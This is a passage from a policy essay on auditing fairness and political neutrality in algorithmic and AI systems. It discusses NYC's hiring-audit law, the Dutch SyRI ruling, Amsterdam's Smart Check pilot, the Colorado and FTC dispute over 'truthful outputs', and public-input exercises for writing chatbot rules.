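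### An audit that the employer buys

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the software, or face civil penalties.

The law regulates private hiring and doesn't cover what a government's own systems should do. But its design resembles the US neutrality rules. In both, the company under scrutiny arranges the testing, and an agency relies largely on what the company discloses. New York has used this approach since July 2023, and outsiders have checked how well it worked.

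The city's rules require the auditor to calculate the share of each sex and racial group that the software selects, then divide it by the share for the group with the highest share. If the software picks 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 15 percent divided by 20 percent, or 0.75. This is a version of what Chouldechova calls statistical parity, which she considers well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting crime. The rules set no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 meets the audit requirement once it publishes the number, although other laws may still make it liable for discrimination.

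The auditor can't have helped to build or use the software, or have a financial interest in the companies that did. But the employer or its software supplier chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be accommodating about which data to use, even though the formula itself leaves little discretion. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and the employer decides whether its software does. A company that says its recruiters give more weight to the interview doesn't need an audit.

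In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may be violating it, may not use such software, or may have decided that its software doesn't count. The researchers called this "null compliance". It may be worse for the city than open violation, which an inspector could at least identify.

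New York's state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, reports that the department had found one possible violation among 32 companies and that the comptroller's staff found 17 that it had missed. According to an announcement of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or published an audit.

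New York City also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but agencies may still have left some out.

The US neutrality rules avoid part of this problem, because an agency knows when it has bought a chatbot. In other respects they require less than New York does, since OMB's memorandum sets no fixed formula and does not require an outside auditor. An agency could weaken an auditor's financial tie to the vendor by choosing the auditor itself and charging the vendor for the work. The auditor would then want to please the agency, which is safer for the public unless the agency has a political preference.

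### What a Dutch court required

An outside check also fails when the government keeps the system secret. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine records, such as tax and benefits data, from many public bodies and flag people for fraud investigation. Civil-society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

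The judges accepted that preventing benefit fraud was a good reason to use people's data, but they objected to how little anyone could verify. The government wouldn't disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared fraudsters would adapt. People didn't automatically find out that SyRI had flagged them, so they couldn't contest the result. The court also couldn't tell whether the system discriminated, which was a concern because the authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

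The court required a fair balance between the system's benefits and its intrusion into people's lives, with enough transparency and safeguards for others to check that balance. It didn't ban risk scoring or order the government to publish the model. A government that wants to keep part of a system secret can still try to meet the court's standard, for example by letting an independent body inspect it.

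GSA could likewise defend the secret bias tests in its March draft by arguing that companies would adapt to tests they could see. That concern is reasonable in both cases, but it doesn't explain why no independent person should see the material. The legal argument applies less well here, because SyRI processed personal data about people who could face an investigation, whereas a visitor who gets a slanted answer about voter ID suffers no comparable intrusion.

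### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

In 2021, Amsterdam began work on a fairer system called Smart Check, a model meant to help staff decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. The model's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a privacy assessment, a human-rights assessment and an ethics guide. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* describes an "explainable boosting machine" that used 15 criteria, none of them a sensitive trait such as nationality. This kind of model adds up a separate score for each criterion, so staff can see why it flagged someone.

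Leaving nationality out didn't prevent the model from treating nationalities differently, because other criteria can correlate with nationality. In tests, the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men. In response, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

In a common version of this technique, the developer weights past cases so that each group has the same weighted rate of problems. Suppose the city has 400 past investigations of migrants and 600 of Dutch nationals. Investigators found a problem in 120 of the migrants' cases (30 percent) and 60 of the Dutch cases (10 percent), or 18 percent overall. The developer would choose weights that bring both groups' rates to 18 percent.

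| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, problem found | 120 | 0.60 | 72 |
| Migrants, no problem | 280 | 1.17 | 328 |
| Dutch nationals, problem found | 60 | 1.80 | 108 |
| Dutch nationals, no problem | 540 | 0.91 | 492 |

Weighting the cases this way removes a distortion if investigators had been looking harder at migrants, but adds one if the difference was real. These numbers are invented, but anyone using the method faces the same uncertainty, because the records contain only what investigators found. The weights also make a few cases very influential. Each Dutch case with a problem now counts three times as much as a migrant case with one, so the model will associate problems with whatever those 60 people happen to have in common.

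Amsterdam then ran a pilot on live applications. According to The Digital Speaker, the bias had reversed and was now against Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund confirms that a bias against women remained in the pilot, in its description of an investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center says the city found the system neither fair nor effective. The register gives the end date as September 2023. It isn't clear how much of the reversal came from the reweighting, because the people who applied during the pilot may have differed from those in the old records.

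The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a citizens' body concerned with work and income. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) says the council provided valuable input on the design and use of the algorithm. The council also raised objections, but its role was advisory, and the city went ahead with the pilot. This kind of consultation works best for people who want a better version of the system. If someone complains that Smart Check flags the wrong applicants, the city can respond by changing the weights, but no adjustment will satisfy a person who thinks the city shouldn't score poor people for suspicion at all.

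Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of its own measurements. The city deserves credit for testing the model on real cases, accepting the results and later giving several versions of the model and the data to reporters who requested them. A government that tests a chatbot for neutrality could do the same. It should probably decide before the pilot what result would make it stop, because by the end it will have spent a lot of money and will be tempted to try one more correction.

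### Whether correcting a disparity makes an output untrue

Amsterdam's officials thought the first version of their model was biased and saw their changes to it as repairs. The Trump administration has taken nearly the opposite view of state laws against algorithmic discrimination. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, the president told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws*).

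The main target was Colorado, whose 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help decide matters like who gets a job or medical care. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the term covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, with an exception for using AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to retrain or constrain Grok to fit Colorado's views on fairness.

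The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Its lawyers claimed that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies discriminate by race and sex. Prentzel (2026), in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI*, quotes their complaint that the law put preferred demographic characteristics "over accurate and merit-based outputs".

No judge has decided whether that is true. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that the court paused enforcement because the legislature was likely to replace the law, which it did in May. The new version drops the separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination law. It gives people notice when software will materially influence an important decision about them, and lets them correct their data and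 ask for human review if the decision goes against them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in early October and that a hearing on the detailed rules was due later that month.

The change didn't satisfy the FTC. Its July *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's answers without telling them, even when it does so to comply with a state law. A company could avoid this by plainly telling consumers that the model has priorities other than accuracy. Ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as deception, because they come from the limits of the technology rather than a decision to mislead. However, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* notes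 that the FTC has no test to tell a mistake from deliberate steering. After comments closed at the end of July, the agency hadn't said when it would adopt a final version.

Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), rejected the premise that AI outputs are neutral to begin with, arguing that developers shape them at every stage. They also argued that consumers expect the products they buy to obey the law, and that correcting unlawful bias doesn't make a model less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center also denied that removing bias reduces accuracy and cited more than a decade of research on AI systems.

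Other critics objected to the FTC's role or its legal reasoning. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, wrote that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". The International Center for Law & Economics said it knew of no state AI law that was impossible to obey alongside the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* found that the agency had made almost no argument for overriding state law.

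Both sides claim too much about accuracy. Some corrections clearly improve it. The attorneys general mention a genetic test that works less well for patients who aren't white because most of the data came from white people. Adding data from other patients would make the results both fairer and more accurate.

But a correction can also reduce accuracy. In the worked example on COMPAS, 608 of the 1,000 predictions for the first group are correct. If the developer lowers that group's false positive rate to 29 percent while keeping PPV at 0.6, the number falls to 572, because the tool misses more of the people who reoffend. Chouldechova found the same problem in the real data. To match the white false positive rate in this way, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 percent of the black defendants who reoffended, which she calls a substantial drop in accuracy. The attorneys general can defend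 such a trade as fair, but they can't say that it leaves accuracy unchanged.

Many corrections change how a prediction is used without changing the prediction. A bank may estimate that an applicant has an 8 percent chance of defaulting, then raise its cutoff for lending from 7 percent to 10. The applicant now qualifies for the loan, but the estimate is as true as it was before. Colorado's laws were about decisions of this kind, so the phrase "truthful outputs" fits them badly. It fits better where a state would make a company misreport the estimate itself.

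The phrase also assumes that the uncorrected output was true. Suppose a hiring tool learns from managers' past ratings of their staff. If the managers underrated older workers, the tool can predict the ratings perfectly and still be wrong about who would do the job well. A developer who adjusts it moves the output away from the ratings and possibly closer to the truth. Checking whether the adjusted output is more accurate requires evidence about job performance that doesn't come from the same managers.

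The administration has a reasonable point about undisclosed changes to accurate predictions, but it has stretched that point to cover laws that mostly require something else. It has also treated its preferred version of a model's output as the unaltered one. As a buyer, it demands that developers keep certain judgements out of their models and calls the result truthful, but when Colorado makes a demand about discrimination, it calls the model truthful before the change.

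### How far the comparison goes

Chouldechova's result has a fairly close counterpart in chatbots, where unequal evidence can cause the kind of conflict that unequal base rates cause in COMPAS. Take the paired requests for research showing that voter impersonation is rare or common. If ten sound studies support the first view and two support the second, a chatbot that cites them all will fail a test requiring equal amounts of evidence in both answers. Evening out the amounts would make it fail a test for complete, accurate answers. Whoever wrote the specification has to say which test matters more.

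This is only an analogy. No equation links the scores on different neutrality tests, so a better model might do well on several at once. The argument that full neutrality is impossible depends on people rejecting one another's baselines, whereas Chouldechova's proof depends only on arithmetic.

The problem of auditors depending on whoever pays them carries over to audits of neutrality with fewer caveats, and if anything it should be worse there. An auditor under Local Law 144 divides one percentage by another, and anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. Auditing a chatbot also involves choosing the questions and the judges, so an auditor can favour a client in ways that repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal.

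The comparison fails because ProPublica and Northpointe had outcomes they could both check. They disagreed about which error mattered, but either could look up who had reoffended. Those shared facts allowed the dispute to end in an equation rather than an exchange of accusations.

Those facts were less reliable than they looked, because COMPAS is supposed to predict crime and court records show only the crimes that the police connect to a person. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If half of each of two groups reoffends, but the police catch 90 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 70 percent in the other, the records will show base rates of 45 and 35 percent. If the tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for both groups, measured against those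 records, its false positive rates will be 35 and 23 percent. An analyst would find an unavoidable conflict between two definitions of fairness, even though the difference came entirely from how often the police caught reoffenders in each group.

The same is true of the factual part of the voter-ID question. The count of 31 incidents covers only detected cases, and better detection could raise it. Researchers know what kind of evidence would make the count more accurate, and a chatbot's answer can improve as the count does.

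No later record could settle the other half, whether voters should have to show ID. Two years of elections under a photo-ID law might reveal how many eligible people stayed at home and whether anyone tried to vote under a false name, but a supporter and an opponent could agree on every number and still disagree about the law. The nearest substitute for such a record is a survey of how each side rates the chatbot's answer. The survey measures whether people accept the answer, but unlike an arrest record, it can't show that either side was mistaken.

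## Judging whether the deciders have the right to decide

Nobody can prove which side is right about photo-ID laws, so a government can't defend its evaluators by pointing to their record on that question. It has to show that they have the right to decide. Elected officials, developers, experts and representative panels of the public could each claim this right. The philosopher Seth Lazar asks what people use the power that algorithms give them over others for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. A good answer on voter ID satisfies only the first of these concerns.

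### Elected officials

The government's case has three premises:

1. An agency's chatbot speaks for the government.
2. Voters choose the people who run the government and can remove them.
3. People whom voters can remove may decide, within the law, what the government says.

If all three hold, an elected administration may write the rules for an agency's chatbot. This argument is a good one for most subjects. For example, an administration that wants the tax office's chatbot to promote electronic filing doesn't need a panel's permission, and voters who dislike the policy can elect someone else.

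The argument is weaker for elections, because voters need information that the people in office haven't slanted. An administration that supports photo-ID laws could have its chatbots exaggerate voter impersonation, or explain badly how to get a free ID card, and so slightly reduce its chance of being voted out. Journalists and the opposition would probably notice such a claim on a public web page, but they could more easily miss it from a chatbot, which answers each visitor separately and may word every answer differently.

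Promising neutrality also changes what an election victory can justify. An administration that calls its chatbot neutral, instead of openly presenting its own view, makes a promise to its opponents as well as its supporters. Winning the election gave it the right to make that promise, but doesn't make its officials good judges of whether the chatbot is neutral. Lawfare found the US principles mostly desirable, but warned that their merits depended on officials following them rather than using purchasing to punish companies they considered too left-wing.

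John Rawls's idea of public reason suggests what the opponents could fairly demand. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that on basic matters such as the right to vote, officials should justify their use of power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. "This count comes from published research" meets that standard, but "systemic racism is a dogma" doesn't, because many reasonable people accept the concept. A rule that made chatbots affirm systemic racism would fail for the same reason. Under Rawls's standard, someone must still decide who is reasonable, but officials can't justify a rule by saying that the other side lost the election.

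### Developers

A developer can argue that people generally have the right to decide what they make, that it made the model, and that customers who dislike the model can choose another. Coyne accepts part of this argument. He adds that everyone knows who is responsible for a harmful answer when developers keep control of the decisions, and that handing decisions to raters can make this less clear.

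One objection is that very few people make these decisions and nobody elected them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes its Model Spec, a public specification of how its models should behave. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from departments such as research, law and policy approve the final version. The public can comment but has no vote. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that whoever controls a model's political alignment controls a form of political speech, can change it without notice, and currently faces no outside check on the model's political content. Visitors to a government agency's website also can't choose another model.

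Publishing the rules answers some of these concerns, but explaining a rule doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. Lazar argues that people subject to power are owed explanations, because otherwise they can't tell whether those who hold it are using it properly. OpenAI's Model Spec lets readers tell whether a strange answer is a mistake or what the company intended. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

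Developers can reply more convincingly that the alternative may be worse. If a company can't decide what its model says to the public, the government may decide instead, which should worry people who want to criticise the government. This is a good reason to protect developers from the state, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how a state agency talks to citizens about elections. An agency that uses a vendor's default answers on voter ID should therefore examine them and take responsibility for them.

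### Experts

Some people know far more about voter ID than others. The case for experts is that these people would make better decisions about the chatbot's answers, and that the people who would decide best should have the right to decide.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people have better political judgement than others, but argues that being right doesn't give someone authority over others. In his view, nobody can have authority on grounds that some reasonable people would reject, and people can reasonably disagree about who the political experts are. Education may improve judgement, for example, but educated people may share biases that nobody has yet identified.

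An expert on election fraud can judge how reliable the count of 31 incidents is, but she can't determine from her research how many eligible voters it would be acceptable to inconvenience to stop one more incident. OpenAI similarly writes that an AI model's intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values.

A supporter of experts could answer that ignoring competence is reckless, since an uninformed panel might vote to remove an accurate statistic. Estlund's view also accounts for competence, since he thinks democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to reach better decisions than chance would. An arrangement that respected both points would give experts a limited job, such as ruling on whether each factual claim in an answer is accurate. They would get their authority from the body that appointed them and would have to publish their reasons.

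### Representative panels

Supporters of panels argue that a random sample resembles the public, that each member has an equal vote, and that a fair procedure gives people reason to accept a result they dislike. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has applied the idea of fair procedure to AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains his view that the aim is to find principles that people widely consider fair, through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines.

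However, someone has to choose the panel's questions, edit its proposals and decide what to do with them. An organiser who dislikes the outcome can often ignore it, and voters can't remove the panel's members as they can a president. Coyne acknowledges that people recoil from being ruled by one randomly chosen person, although he thinks a representative group is easier to accept.

Panels may still have authority despite these problems. An organiser can publish every choice it makes and agree beforehand to follow the panel's result. In the experiments so far, developers have done much better at publishing their choices than at giving up the final say.

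### What public input has changed

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to reflect the population's age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and added their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

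They then looked for statements with support across different groups. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their votes and gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus" (GAC):

GAC = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement backed by 95 percent of A and 70 percent of B has 87 percent support overall, but its GAC is only 0.665. A statement backed by 86 percent of each group has slightly less support overall but a higher GAC, 0.74. The researchers' cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would get in.

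*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles chosen by most participants govern everybody. The formula protects a minority that the software identifies as a group, but not one scattered across both groups. If 10 percent of each group rejects a rule, the rule still scores 0.81 and passes.

The researchers' own choices, apart from the votes, also influenced the result. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI after having trouble with the data from a pilot that included them. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They kept 95 ideas because that constitution contained 95, then reworded them as instructions for a judge model. Huang and colleagues list these decisions and have published the anonymised votes, so critics can try other choices.

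The public's constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's, but it put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, and did about as well at mathematics and language.

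The two models showed no measurable difference in which political groups' opinions they reflected more closely than others. But the public's version was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. It was more likely to answer questions that evidence could settle. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. A chatbot trained this way might give the impersonation count but decline to judge photo-ID laws.

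One principle in the public's constitution is that answers should be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". The participants ended up with much the same word as the US executive order, without settling what it meant. Selecting statements for broad agreement probably encourages such vague words, because people who disagree about voter ID can all vote for "objective". They would find it harder to agree if the organisers showed them two replies on voter ID and asked which a public agency should give.

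For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of a series of prompts on which opinions were likely to differ, and to explain their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time, with the largest gaps on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The agreement depends on how the model interpreted the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretation.

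Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, postponed or rejected. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, one adopted change clarified that the model could write political content about any topic, politician or party for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass political targeting.

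That was a sensible reason to refuse, since participants had judged individual answers without considering what would happen if millions of people requested them. The refusal also shows that the participants were advisers. OpenAI writes that public input is less likely to change the rules that rank highest in its Model Spec, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't override. The company also admits that a process with many automated steps may not offer enough legitimacy.

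OpenAI reported changes to the text of its Model Spec, but not how much they changed any model's answers. The company says the text usually describes behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months. To measure the effect of the public's input, OpenAI would need to compare a model trained on the revised text with an otherwise identical one trained on the old text, as Huang and colleagues did with their two constitutions.

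A later OpenAI project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the same participants to find out why people preferred certain answers. The researchers collected about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, participants favoured giving the arguments on each side and, on average, opposed taking a clear, one-sided stance. The researchers then tested whether scores based on the criteria predicted the preferences of 982 people on 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time.

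That is better than chance, but it leaves a lot of disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues also published a shorter list for each prompt, usually with four compatible criteria, and warned that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. A company that trained on the short list would lose much of the disagreement in the full one. Hitzig and colleagues present both lists mainly as tools for studying disagreement and comparing models with the people surveyed.

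The Swiss AI Initiative, led by universities, is a public-sector example. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the developers of the initiative's language model wrote an 11-article charter, drawing on Swiss constitutional norms, and used a judge model to apply it to controversial topics. They surveyed 163 Swiss residents, who mostly agreed with every article. The charter guided the model's training, but the residents were approving principles that the developers had already written. People often agree with general principles, so asking them about disputed answers would have been more informative. The initiative plans to invite wider participation in revising the charter.

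| Exercise | Who took part | Who had the final say | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | The researchers, using a consensus formula | Changed an experimental model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Changed the specification; effect on answers not reported |
| Hitzig and colleagues | Much the same people, plus 297 new ones for the validation study | The researchers, with help from language models | Produced criteria for comparing models |
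| *Apertus* | 163 Swiss residents | The developers | Residents endorsed a charter that guided training |

At least one idea from the public may have reached a commercial product. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic added respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3. The American participants had asked for answers adapted to people with disabilities, so their input is a plausible source. Even if it was, the addition would reflect only a small share of the 95 ideas they approved. It isn't clear that any government has given a citizens' assembly binding power over what a model says.

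### Whether government purchases change public models

The argument that a government is only directing its own speech depends on the rule affecting only the government's own use of AI. If a vendor changes its public model to satisfy an agency, the rule also affects the public, including people abroad who can't vote in the country that made the rule.

This spillover is less likely where a vendor keeps separate models for government, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. No published study appears to show that a developer changed its public model because of a procurement rule, and Lawfare discusses such a change only as an argument a developer could make. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their public models' political bias within four months of the US order. They may have wanted to reassure federal buyers, but they also had reason to reassure ordinary customers in both parties and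 to answer critics.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* suggests a way to look for spillover. It tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed that identity, then asked about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. The systems behaved very differently on the contested political topics, and their behaviour changed between versions. The audit wasn't designed to test whether government contracts caused those changes.

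Researchers could run such an audit before and after a procurement rule takes effect, comparing companies that sell to US agencies with companies that don't. Suppose the share of answers that take a side on abortion falls by 8 percentage points among the government's vendors and by 5 points among the other companies. If the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, the rule could explain at most the 3-point difference. That difference might still come from lawsuits or different customers. Training records that mentioned the rule would be much stronger evidence that it caused the change.

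OMB's memorandum already lets agencies ask vendors about changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies could also ask whether a vendor changed its public model to meet American contract terms, and publish the answer. People outside the government would then at least know whether a purchasing rule had affected the chatbot they use.

### Four tests for a neutrality rule

A reader can examine an arrangement without first deciding which political side is right:

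- *Reversal*: would the rule's supporters accept it if their opponents appointed the evaluators?
- *Names*: can the public find out who the evaluators are and who chose them?
- *Appeal*: can the people affected contest a verdict before someone who didn't make it?
- *Change*: is there a known procedure for revising the standard?

The reversal test works best on particular words. GSA's clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". A supporter of photo ID may be comfortable with that phrase while a Republican administration applies it. To apply the test, she can imagine an official appointed by a Democratic president deciding that "ID laws protect confidence in elections" is ideological and must be removed. If that worries her, the phrase already gives officials too much discretion. An opponent of photo ID can do the same with a rule against "misinformation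 about voting". Both might accept a requirement to report the number of voter impersonation cases accurately and name the source, because it gives either party's appointees less discretion.

This test is a rough way of applying Rawls's demand for reasons that others could accept, and it has similar limits. A committed partisan may expect the other side to cheat under any rule and so reject them all. Both parties might also accept a bad rule, such as a ban on the chatbot mentioning elections. The test can expose a rule that people like only because their own side controls it, but it can't show that the resulting answers are true or useful.

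The other tests matter because even a well-worded rule can have bad evaluators. Publishing the evaluators' names lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, and an appeal gives someone a chance to correct a mistake. A procedure for changing the standard gives the losing side a reason to keep arguing within the system, and makes it harder for officials to change the standard quietly after seeing a result they dislike.

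### Agency officials and a cross-party panel

Under current US rules, agency officials decide whether a model meets the contract. A hypothetical alternative is a twelve-member panel, created by Congress, to oversee agency chatbots that answer questions about elections. Leaders of each major party would appoint six members. The panel would publish its methods and retired test questions, have specialists check factual claims, and hear complaints from vendors and users. It would uphold a complaint only if at least four of each party's appointees voted to do so.

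| Test | Agency officials | Cross-party panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Likely to fail while officials can decide for themselves what is "ideological" | More likely to pass, because each party already appoints half |
| Names | The contracting officer is known to the vendor, but the staff who judge the answers may not be | Passes, because the panel publishes its members and who appointed them |
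| Appeal | Vendors have one, but visitors don't | Both can complain, but someone outside the panel would have to hear appeals against its rulings |
| Change | Passes in part | Passes if the panel must give notice, invite comments and record its vote |

The officials' arrangement has shown some openness to change, since GSA revised its clause after two rounds of public comment. But the agency put the final text into use before finishing formal rulemaking. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that Tillipman, the procurement scholar, thought industry had an adequate opportunity to respond, while McSherry of EFF thought GSA should have "done this properly in the first place". Both have a point, because GSA took a faster route that its rules allowed, but it had a known procedure it could have followed.

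Someone might complain that the chatbot's reply on voter impersonation leaves out GAO's caveat about unreported cases. Specialists could confirm that GAO made the point, and members from both parties would probably agree to add it. If someone demanded that the chatbot drop the impersonation count altogether, a vendor could offer to delete it under the present arrangement, and a contracting officer could accept. The panel could order the deletion only if at least four appointees of the party that benefits from the count agreed.

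This protection can lead to deadlock. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign-finance law, has six seats, and no party can hold more than three. It needs four votes for most important decisions and has often split evenly in contested cases. If the chatbot panel split evenly, the original reply would stand, which would favour whoever wrote it, usually the vendor. The panel could instead use a fallback, such as giving the well-supported facts and each side's best case, but members would have to agree on it before they knew which party it would help.

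Party appointees also don't represent voters who support neither party, or those who disagree with their own party about photo ID. The panel should therefore also look at ratings from a representative sample, broken down by people's views on photo ID. Those ratings would cover only the replies tested and, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge, testers don't know what the best possible replies are. Letting each side submit replies would stop the vendor from controlling the choice by writing all the replies itself.

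Officials still have advantages over a cross-party panel. Voters can remove the president who appoints their agency's leaders, whereas panel members would answer to the public only indirectly. Officials can also act quickly when a chatbot gives out the wrong polling date. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, a panel would be a waste of money. The case for a panel is strongest where the people in power stand to gain or lose from the answer, as they do on voting rules. Congress and the president would still decide whether agency chatbots must be neutral, and the panel would judge whether they were.

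To give the panel that role, Congress would have to make the panel's rulings binding on the agency and protect panel members from being dismissed over them. Otherwise the agency could consult the panel and then do as it liked, as Amsterdam did when its citizens' council objected to the welfare algorithm.
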